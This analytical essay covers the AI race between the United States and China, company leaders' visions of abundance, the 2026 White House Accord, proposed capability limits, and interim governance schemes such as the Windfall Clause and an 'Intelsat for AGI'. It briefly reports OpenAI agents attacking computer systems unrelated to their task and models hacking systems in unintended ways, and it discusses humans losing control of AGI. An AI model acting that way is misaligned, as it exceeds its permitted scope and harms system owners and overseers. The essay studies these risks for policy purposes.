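Corr concludes that the G7 and NATO should set up a joint AI task force within months, because five years might be too late. The physicist Max Tegmark thinks such haste would be disastrous. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a suicide race because he expects humans to lose control of AGI whichever side builds it first.

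Tegmark also promises abundance, but he does so to argue for restraint. He would have each country set safety standards for AI in its own interest, as countries already do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that met the standards but would have to hold back AGI until they could show they could control it. The United States and China would later have reason to align their rules and press other countries to follow. Tegmark thinks this would make both countries much richer than either would become by taking over the planet.

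Even fairly modest growth could enrich a country more than taking over today's entire world economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so owning all of it would make the country about four times richer. Fivefold growth with an unchanged share would make it richer still. But a government that expects to win the race thinks it can have both the growth and a larger share. Tegmark answers that it would lose control of the AGI it needed to win. He also thinks AGI would add little for now to what controllable tools can provide. That claim is harder to defend if AGI would speed up science as much as Amodei expects.

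A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that the main disagreement is over whether losing control of AI or living under permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. In the race models, this is partly a disagreement about enmity. Amodei finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", so he would rate an authoritarian victory as nearly as bad as a disaster. Promising the loser more wealth would do little to change this, because he is worried about how the winner would govern. An article in Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, objects that he divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that the US government can't be trusted with such power either.

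### What other company leaders promise

Sam Altman of OpenAI has used abundance as a reason to build faster. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he predicted enormous shared prosperity but warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would be a scarce resource that "wars get fought over" and that mostly served the rich. Four months later he joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years.

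This makes some sense, since people have less reason to fight over something plentiful. But extra data centres in Texas reduce a shortage in China only if Chinese companies can use them. If they can't, the Chinese government may see Stargate mainly as a sign that China is falling behind.

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, proposes first solving the alignment problem, which means making sure AI systems reliably do what people want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country control too much of it. He didn't explain who would prevent that concentration. A year earlier, in the *Washington Post*, he had described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, and insisted that there was "no third option".

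Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has come closer to Drexler's argument. In a June 2025 interview with *WIRED*, he said that if AI helped make clean energy almost free, countries could afford to desalinate seawater and would no longer have to compete for fresh water. Asked whether people would then become less selfish, he said he hoped so. In his example, though, people change after abundance arrives, while Drexler's argument depends on the prospect of abundance changing what they do beforehand.

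In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. In a blog post about the change, Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika pointed to global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead.

According to McDowell (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, Hassabis told investors in 2010 that his company, DeepMind, would solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else". He later gave away AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Millions of researchers can use its predictions without leaving fewer for anyone else. DeepMind shared less of AlphaFold 3, which is more useful for designing drugs. It published the system in May 2024 without the code, then released the code six months later, after scientists protested, for non-commercial use only. Sharing seems to have become harder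 as the commercial value of the work increased.

Elon Musk spoke of an "age of abundance" at the White House in September 2026. In July, the investor Vinod Khosla had said that politics would have to permit abundance. His condition may refer to regulation, but it also applies to rival governments, which have good reason not to permit abundance if they see it as someone else's victory.

### Two national plans

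The American and Chinese governments published their own plans three days apart in July 2025.

| | America's AI Action Plan | China's Global AI Governance Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Promised benefit | A "new golden age of human flourishing" for Americans | AI as an international public good |
| Who should lead | The United States, which aims for "global dominance" | The United Nations as the main channel, alongside a new organisation that China offered to host in Shanghai |
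| Offer to other countries | American chips, models and standards for countries that join its AI alliance | Help for developing countries with infrastructure, training and access |
| Approach to the rival | Keep advanced chips from adversaries and counter Chinese influence in international bodies | No rival named, but Premier Li Qiang warned against AI becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies |

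The United States and China have each proposed an arrangement they would help to run, with benefits for countries that join. The United States offers China nothing, and the Chinese plan, though open to everyone in principle, doesn't explain what the United States would gain by giving up its lead.

These positions also reflect each country's access to computing power. The United States leads in advanced chips and gains from deciding who can buy them, while China has less computing power and would gain from rules that spread access. Krasner found the same pattern in international communications, where states that could act alone had little interest in common rules. So even if China's preference for shared governance is sincere, it may not last if China takes the lead.

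A government may refuse to sign even a vague promise of shared benefits if it dislikes what the promise implies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, China and dozens of other countries signed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, though he also promised that American AI would benefit workers.

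### The call to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the same vision of cured diseases and abundance, then gives two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

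Amodei had held much the same vision for two years while Anthropic kept releasing models, so the vision alone can't explain why he changed his mind. He told CBS News that the speed of progress was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). His belief in the benefits may still have affected what he asked for, which was perhaps an extra year or two for safety work. Someone who saw only danger in AI might have called for a permanent ban.

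His plan has three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, so they could check whether the companies were keeping their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors.

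In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it set the pace. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and telling investors that it could eventually compete for $30 trillion of revenue. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would stay ahead. Amodei himself says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not lose their commercial position and the United States would not lose its lead.

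This doesn't show he was insincere. In the race models, too, the leader gains most from a calmer race. But a proposal that protects its author's position is weak evidence that a vision has changed how he sees his interests. Giving outsiders access is better evidence, because it could expose embarrassing failures. According to Karpf, Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the proposal, although praising it was much easier for them than slowing down would be.

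In November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps that Anthropic has taken towards them. He argues that the size of the risks depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. That month, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest public share offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Its new shareholders may share his vision of the future but still object to a delay that costs them money.

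### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection in the two-page text:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.
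2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that checks them from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

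None of the four layers limits speed. A company could satisfy its auditors and still release models twice as often as before, which is why Gan expects the Accord not to slow the race. The audits might cause some delay if a board held back a model until engineers fixed a fault. But on the same occasion, Trump backed building more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

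The audits could also help with the assurance problem, since a company may take more care if it knows its competitors do too. But the auditors report to each company's own board, which may reassure directors and shareholders more than competitors, unless the companies share what they learn at their meetings. No Chinese developer signed, so American companies learn nothing new from the Accord about their main foreign rivals.

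Recent accidents and public opinion explain the Accord better than a shared vision does. The Accord asks companies to stop their models from hacking systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the need for public confidence in the technology, and that the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force. Companies that expect regulation have a reason to act first and influence the rules.

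### Agreeing on a limit

Two months later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on a limit to how far AI could exceed human ability, and raise it only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This goes further than the Accord because it could mean giving up part of the promised end state.

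They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much more capable without making it much better at predicting text.

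This looks much like Fearon's first stage of cooperation. Both companies say they want limits, and now they have to choose one. The choice is partly technical, but it could also determine who has to slow down. A company whose strength lies in predicting text would reach a perplexity limit early, while one that relied on reinforcement learning could keep going. Kaplan's objections may be entirely correct and still favour some companies. It is too early to know whether the exchange will lead to an agreement, but two companies that have promised much the same end state are at least discussing the interim.

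### Chips and nuclear weapons

Governments have been less accommodating. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using data centres in other countries to rent Nvidia chips that they could not import. According to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*, the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

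The rule could slow one side of the race without making the race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if enmity is 0.5, doubling a lead of 0.1 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. But if the restrictions also convince the runner-up that it will get nothing from a rival's victory, raising its enmity to 1, safety falls back to 0.2. Copeland's work on trade suggests that expecting to be shut out can also make a state more willing to act early.

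The US has not consistently denied China chips. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The decision gave China more access to computing power, but commercial motives are enough to explain it. Nvidia wanted the sales, and some officials thought Chinese dependence on American chips would be useful.

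The two governments have made at least one direct promise about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow and included no inspections. Neither side had to give up anything it was likely to want, since no leader gains much from letting software start a nuclear war. Fear of a common disaster is again enough to explain the agreement.

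Shared visions may still have had some effect in these cases, since leaders rarely explain all their motives and a belief in abundance could make someone more willing to listen to a warning. Based on the race models, a more specific sign would be a leader offering a rival a dependable share of the gains to calm the race. Neither the Accord nor the proposed capability limits contain such an offer, and the chip rule does the reverse. Amodei's 2024 proposal does contain one, but his coalition would have to win first.

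### Whether the visions hide the dispute

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* groups positive visions into five broad types, including futures in which different communities live by their own values and futures in which humanity bargains with AI for a portion of the universe. According to the survey, such visions tend not to explain how the world would get there, a criticism that applies well beyond the promises of company leaders. The transition is also, according to the survey, the part people can do most about, because choices made then will determine which future they reach.

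It also suggests that the "cure cancer, solve energy" future may not be stable, because somebody would probably push AI development further. People who had agreed only on the cures would then have to argue about power, perhaps with less time and greater differences in strength between them.

Some critics think the visions also give authority to the people who write them. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. If the public accepts both claims, it has little left to decide except which company to trust. Amodei shares some of this concern and has written that it is dangerous to see companies as shaping the world alone.

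The dispute may also be about whether humans stay in control. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes talking to someone building AI at a large laboratory who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome but thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo found such views common in San Francisco and argues that even optimistic visions leave little room for people to govern themselves. One conversation and a few weeks of impressions can't show how many developers think this way. Still, people could have the promised health and wealth under such an AI, and many who welcomed the promise would reject the arrangement.

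The charge of concealment is too strong for some of these leaders. In the essay that set out his vision, Amodei also wrote that democracies should set the terms. Altman and Hassabis have said who they think should lead too, but they tend to do so separately from their descriptions of abundance, so someone who read only Altman's essays on prosperity could miss how firmly he has taken a side. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, is mostly about the interim. In it, he describes his earlier vision as the dream of a civilisation that had reached adulthood, and doubts whether present institutions are mature enough to handle the power they are about to receive.

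Google DeepMind also launched an institute in September 2026 to study what follows AGI, including how to give everyone a stake in the growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The company's paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 policies on work, welfare and tax for situations ranging from mild disruption to an economy that hardly needs human labour. It recommends building on a negative income tax, under which the government pays people whose income falls below a set level. This would be a definite rule for sharing the gains, which most abundance visions lack. But it works only if the government can tax the gains, and it doesn't address what happens to a country whose rival owns the AI.

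### In defence of vagueness

Vagueness can be useful when two sides aren't ready to settle a dispute but would both gain from talking. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China. It did not challenge that position or say which government was the rightful one. The wording helped the United States and China, then hostile to each other, build a relationship, and they established full diplomatic relations in 1979. If American negotiators had insisted on settling Taiwan's status first, the talks would probably have failed.

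An abundance vision could do something similar for AI. Officials who can't yet discuss chip controls or inspections might start with medicine and clean energy, get to know each other, and move on to harder subjects.

But the communiqué was vague in a different way from most abundance visions, because each government first set out its disagreements with the other in its own words, so readers could see where the dispute was. The two countries also shared an enemy, the Soviet Union, and they could leave Taiwan for later because neither expected the balance of power to change completely within a few years. A country that expects its rival to reach superintelligence soon can't postpone the question of control so easily.

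The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended another kind of vagueness in a 1995 article on "incompletely theorized agreements". People with very different principles can often agree on a particular decision, such as protecting an endangered species, as long as nobody insists on agreeing about the reasons. The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons was an agreement of this kind. Under an abundance vision, people would instead agree on the ultimate goal and leave the particular decisions open. Sunstein's argument is therefore a better case for small practical agreements than for grand visions. The survey's observation that people agree more easily about disasters than about a good life supports the same conclusion.

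In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, the Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave argues that avoiding catastrophe is not enough. He thinks people also need visions of utopia, because they have to decide which changes they want from AGI. He takes the turmoil of the twentieth century as a warning and proposes a pragmatic utopianism based on "humility and hope". He wants to use AGI to help create the conditions in which people can flourish, an approach that has something in common with MacAskill's viatopia.

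A humbler vision should be easier for rivals to share. China and the United States will not agree on a perfect society, but they could both accept one in which people are healthy and future generations can still change course. They would have less to conceal from each other because the vision would leave many questions open. However, it would not settle who controls the most advanced AI in the meantime. Cave's essay also appears on the website of an institute that belongs to one of the leading competitors. Readers may suspect that the company is promoting its own product, which is how Amodei expected in 2024 that people would react to AI companies describing a wonderful future.

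## Proposals that add rules for the interim

Some writers have described a good future and also drafted rules for reaching it. Before accepting such rules, a government or company would want to know who makes decisions in the interim, what it would receive before that future arrives, and what would happen to a party that broke the terms. The proposals range from a contract that one company could sign to a treaty with nine founding countries.

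### A contract to give away the winnings

In race models, AI firms can compete more safely if they promise in advance to give away part of the prize, provided they keep the promise. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out how to turn such a promise into a contract. A company would agree to donate part of its profits if they grew to a significant fraction of the world's output. The share it donated would rise in bands as profits grew, like an income tax.

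| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

These figures are only an illustration. A company whose profits equalled 2% of world output would give away about 10% of them. If its profits reached half of world output, it would give away 44% and still keep profits equal to 28% of world output. When the proposal appeared, Saudi Aramco was the only company above the lowest band. Alphabet's pre-tax profit of about $120 billion in 2024 was just over 0.1% of world output, so it would have owed less than $100 million.

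Payments on this scale wouldn't do much to reduce racing. In the race model with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, giving away 10% of the prize raises the leader's safety only from 0.20 to 0.22, and giving away 44% raises it to 0.36. The clause was mainly for other purposes, such as supporting people who lose their jobs to AI. But *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), suggested that spreading the money internationally could also make countries compete less fiercely for AI's benefits.

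A worried rival would get little from the clause in the interim. The rival would receive no money until the company was already enormous, and would have no say in what the company built. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the clause shares profits but not control. Even if the company paid in stock, the stock would carry no votes.

The company would sign the contract with a separate organisation that would distribute the money. Directors have to act in their company's interest, so a donation of hundreds of billions of dollars might look like a breach of duty. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that American courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost of $649 million today, about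 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. Goodwill from employees, customers and governments might be worth that much.

The harder problem is making the company pay. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that a company with such profits would be "one of the most powerful agents in the world" and might look for loopholes, bribe judges or threaten them. They suggest giving the distributor a stake in the company, having the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor any AI that would help the company in court. The last idea is ingenious, but the company would have to hand over that AI to its opponent while trying to win the case.

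The AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in a 2020 critique, *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, that a company making $11 trillion a year might rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape one year's payment, while the people drafting the clause might have $10 million. Leike calls these numbers made up. Under the illustrative bands and the world economy O'Keefe and colleagues assume for 2060, the company would owe only about $1.7 trillion, but that is still 170,000 times the drafting budget. A commenter replied that beyond some point, more money for lawyers stops helping. That is probably true in court, but a company could also spend the money on changing the law.

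Even honest courts might not make a company keep its promise to share a windfall. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, considers a company that sells its technology, shortly before the breakthrough, to a firm that never signed the clause. The judge would have to estimate how much the body meant to distribute the windfall had lost, and might dismiss the windfall as remote speculation and award very little. Breaking the contract could then cost the company less than keeping it. Promising a special class of shares instead of cash might help, because English courts are more willing to order a party to hand over something unique. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company can't escape the clause by selling the technology, since the price would count as profit, but that assumes the buyer pays close to the technology's full value, which nobody knows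 before the breakthrough.

A company can also renegotiate its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI as a precedent because it had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with the rest going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company. The non-profit may do very well from this, but OpenAI removed the cap before it had ever applied.

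### Sharing technology in return for restraint

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) studied a deal in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard, in return, stops trying to build the most powerful technology. They named the deal after the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would benefit the laggard throughout the interim and would not depend on a court.

Their model has two states, one of which starts a certain number of discoveries ahead. Each round has four steps.

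1. Each state decides whether to pay for research.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If the state in front makes a discovery, there is a fixed chance that it is "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner gains in every later round, and the loser suffers in every later round.
4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead decides how much of its extra knowledge to share.

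Ordinary discoveries are also valuable. To the leader, a discovery that only it has is worth twice as much as one that both states have.

Under the deal, only the leader does research. Each time it makes an ordinary discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the deal ends for good and both are free to race.

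Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail because the laggard expects the payments to stop. Suppose the laggard starts two discoveries behind and would give up if it fell five behind. The leader keeps making discoveries while it pays, and once the gap reaches five, it can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and goes back to research at four, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that, so it sees no point in paying at three, and by the same reasoning the deal never starts. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays two behind and can always rejoin the race.

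In the model, payments sometimes work where sharing doesn't. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. In one example, the leader has a 4% chance of reaching it in each round, so the deal lasts 25 rounds on average. If the breakthrough were close, the laggard would have little time to benefit from sharing. But governments may not consider such a deal until the breakthrough looks close.

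The deal also depends on the size of the gap. In the same example, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more behind, the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing. The deal works only when the gap is two, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect". They also find that the deal needs high stakes. When they cut the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 per round, the leader had less to fear from being overtaken and would not share at any gap.

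Abundance therefore affects this deal in two opposite ways. A larger prize for winning gives the leader more to lose, which can make it more willing to share. But more valuable ordinary discoveries make the deal harder, because the leader gives up more by sharing and the laggard gains more from its own research. If these discoveries are valuable enough, the deal fails whatever the gap between leader and laggard. This kind of bargain could therefore become impossible if AI makes countries much richer before the race is over.

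The deal can still work with some secrecy. Even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, the laggard may not find cheating worthwhile when accidents are likely or the breakthrough is distant. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share one on a fixed schedule. But the leader might have nothing left to share after a run of bad luck, and the laggard would take this for cheating.

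Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban transferring nuclear weapons technology to other countries. Several countries that were nearly able to build a bomb objected that they would get nothing in return. The final text of 1968 obliged members to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology. Some scholars doubt that the United States meant this as a trade, since it also helped countries that stayed outside the treaty. Fuhrmann's study, which linked peaceful nuclear help to weapons programmes, also found that countries in the treaty were less likely to start one.

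In the model, the laggard gets this peace by giving up any chance of reaching transformative AI first, and once the leader gets there, the laggard permanently suffers the harms of losing. It is fairly secure in the interim but gets no share of the end state, which is almost the reverse of what an abundance vision offers. The leader could also promise to share the benefits of transformative AI, but once the leader had won, the laggard could no longer enforce that promise by threatening to rejoin the race. The threat also depends on chips, because a country that had the leader's older designs but couldn't buy enough chips might not be able to use them.

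### A project owned by several countries

Joint ownership would give other countries a formal say in the project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the consortium that built a worldwide satellite network starting in the 1960s. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban other frontier training on their territory unless the project approved it.

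The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders together 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that had not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders.

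Forethought's draft treaty omits the second of these tests. If companies bought the whole 23%, the American 52% would be just over two-thirds of the 77% held by countries, which are the only shares that carry votes. The United States might then be able to make every major decision by itself, including changes to the treaty.

To stop the United States from taking over, half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and every founder would have access to a kill switch. The founders would also divide the encrypted model among themselves, so that nobody could run it unless two-thirds of them agreed. These protections are much stronger than a promise, but they would have to withstand a government using AGI to get round them.

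Countries in good standing would get limited access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with all other countries. A country such as China could benefit without joining, but its share of the 10% would be only about 1% of the project. If the project owned most of an economy a thousand times the size of today's, that 1% would be worth several times the world's current output. By Drexler's reasoning, China should find that very attractive. But only members could buy the best chips, which might still matter to China's leaders.

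The founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's population, and Forethought admits that this is unjust to most of the rest of the world. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. Taiwan and the other countries left out could apply for ordinary membership.

The draft treaty is explicitly an interim arrangement. Members would agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Waiting avoids setting permanent terms too early, but it could also lead members to compete for advantage one last time before the final talks.

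### Shares for anyone who can buy them

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) makes a less ambitious proposal: one or more ordinary companies would build AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy their shares, including governments that compete with the host country. A single country might be able to own up to 20%. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", and Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 moved the industry a little closer to this model.

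Managers and voting shareholders would make the companies' decisions, within limits set by the host government. Owning shares would not necessarily bring much influence. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would outvote all other shareholders by about ten to one.

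Bostrom considers the objection that nobody needs shares if AI leads to astronomical wealth, because a little generosity from the winners would then be enough for everyone. His main argument in reply is that such a future may not seem realistic enough to stop people from making desperate moves beforehand. Shares they already own and can watch rise in value might reassure them more. Investors also get something in the interim, because they can sell their shares at any time.

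The host government could still seize the shares. To guard against this, Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries, and kill switches that work only if enough foreign governments use them together. He also expects rich and powerful Americans who own shares to oppose any seizure, because it would threaten their own property. A rival government may not be convinced. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, and a conflict over AGI would give them a much stronger motive.

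People without savings would own nothing directly, though their governments or charities could buy shares for them. Bostrom answers that a project owned by the US government would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the US. Ownership of such a project and world share ownership are both extremely unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts the project at 0.96 and world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92.

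Bostrom does not expect shares alone to make rivals give up their own AI projects, although they might slow down a little. A Chinese fund that owned 20% of an American company would become very rich if the company succeeded, but the Chinese government would still have to worry about what the American military could do with the company's AI.

### Aiming for a viatopia

MacAskill's viatopia is a standard for judging arrangements like these. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines it as an intermediate society on course for a future close to the best possible, whatever that turns out to be. A footnote specifies that the society's prospects must be worth at least half as much as a guarantee of the best feasible future. If extinction is worth nothing, a society with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction would qualify.

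MacAskill considers it overconfident to decide what the ideal society is and head for it, as utopians do. The opposite approach, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", is to solve the most urgent problem and then the next. MacAskill thinks this won't be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. Someone will have to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve coordination. He compares viatopia to high ground that lost travellers climb to look around when they don't yet know where they should go.

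His provisional list of what a viatopia might need includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. The list also includes keeping many possible futures open and helping better arguments win over time. He takes from Drexler the argument that, for most people, making sure abundance arrives matters more than getting a larger share of it. He doesn't take up Drexler's ideas about defensive weapons and structured transparency in this essay.

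Viatopia mostly leaves open who should control AI in the interim. The list includes the ability to avoid war but not how rivals in a race could acquire it. Because the definition does not specify who should be in charge, American and Chinese officials could both accept it and each conclude that their own victory would give humanity the best chance. The definition does count against permanent settlements, including an end state that one country designs and nobody can later change. MacAskill leaves the concrete details to later essays, where he may address control further.

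Readers of Forethought's newsletter raised the same difficulty in their replies. One argued that "we" have never agreed on where to go, and called the hope of a useful consensus itself utopian. Another liked the goal but asked how AI companies would reach agreement before making irreversible changes. A third worried that most visions of the future come from those companies' leaders. The most enthusiastic reader wanted society to keep its options open forever. These are only a few comments, but even readers who welcomed the idea asked about the interim.

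### What a likely winner would accept

| Proposal | Who decides in the interim | What others receive before the end state | If a party breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | The company | Nothing until profits pass 0.1% of world output | The distributor can sue |
| Technology sharing | Each state, but only the leader pursues transformative AI | A steady supply of older discoveries | The race resumes |
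| Intelsat for AGI | Mainly the United States, with limits on major decisions | Shares, access to AI and promises about sovereignty | Members cut off trade or use kill switches |
| Open Global Investment | Managers, voting shareholders and the host government | Shares they can sell | Investors sue, or foreign governments seize local data centres |
| Viatopia | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

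A company that expects to win has good reason to avoid the Windfall Clause. The promise cost only $649 million in the earlier example because success was unlikely and decades away. If a board thought it had an even chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in five years, the cost would be about $1.4 trillion. Directors could hardly justify paying that much for goodwill. Given what Anthropic has told investors about its prospects, it may already be too late for the leading companies to sign at a low cost.

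A leader that is sure of winning might still share its technology if it fears the laggard's accidents enough. In Stafford and Trager's model, this fear can keep the leader sharing however far ahead it is, as long as ordinary discoveries aren't too valuable. The deal also removes the leader's only competitor. A leader that thinks accidents are unlikely doesn't have the safety reason to share.

Bostrom's proposal is probably the easiest for a likely winner to accept. The company gets money when it needs it most, and its founders can stay in control by keeping the shares with the most votes. Drexler's argument about the falling value of wealth supports the proposal, because founders who expect to be extremely rich lose little by selling half of the profits. But the founders would be giving up what they care about least, and a share of the profits isn't enough to reassure a rival that fears domination.

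The United States might accept Forethought's project even if it expected to win the race, because it would keep most of the power and still needs the other founders. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts and materials. Together these countries could demand real limits on American control. Their bargaining power would shrink once AGI could help the United States make these things itself, which might happen before the talks on permanent terms.
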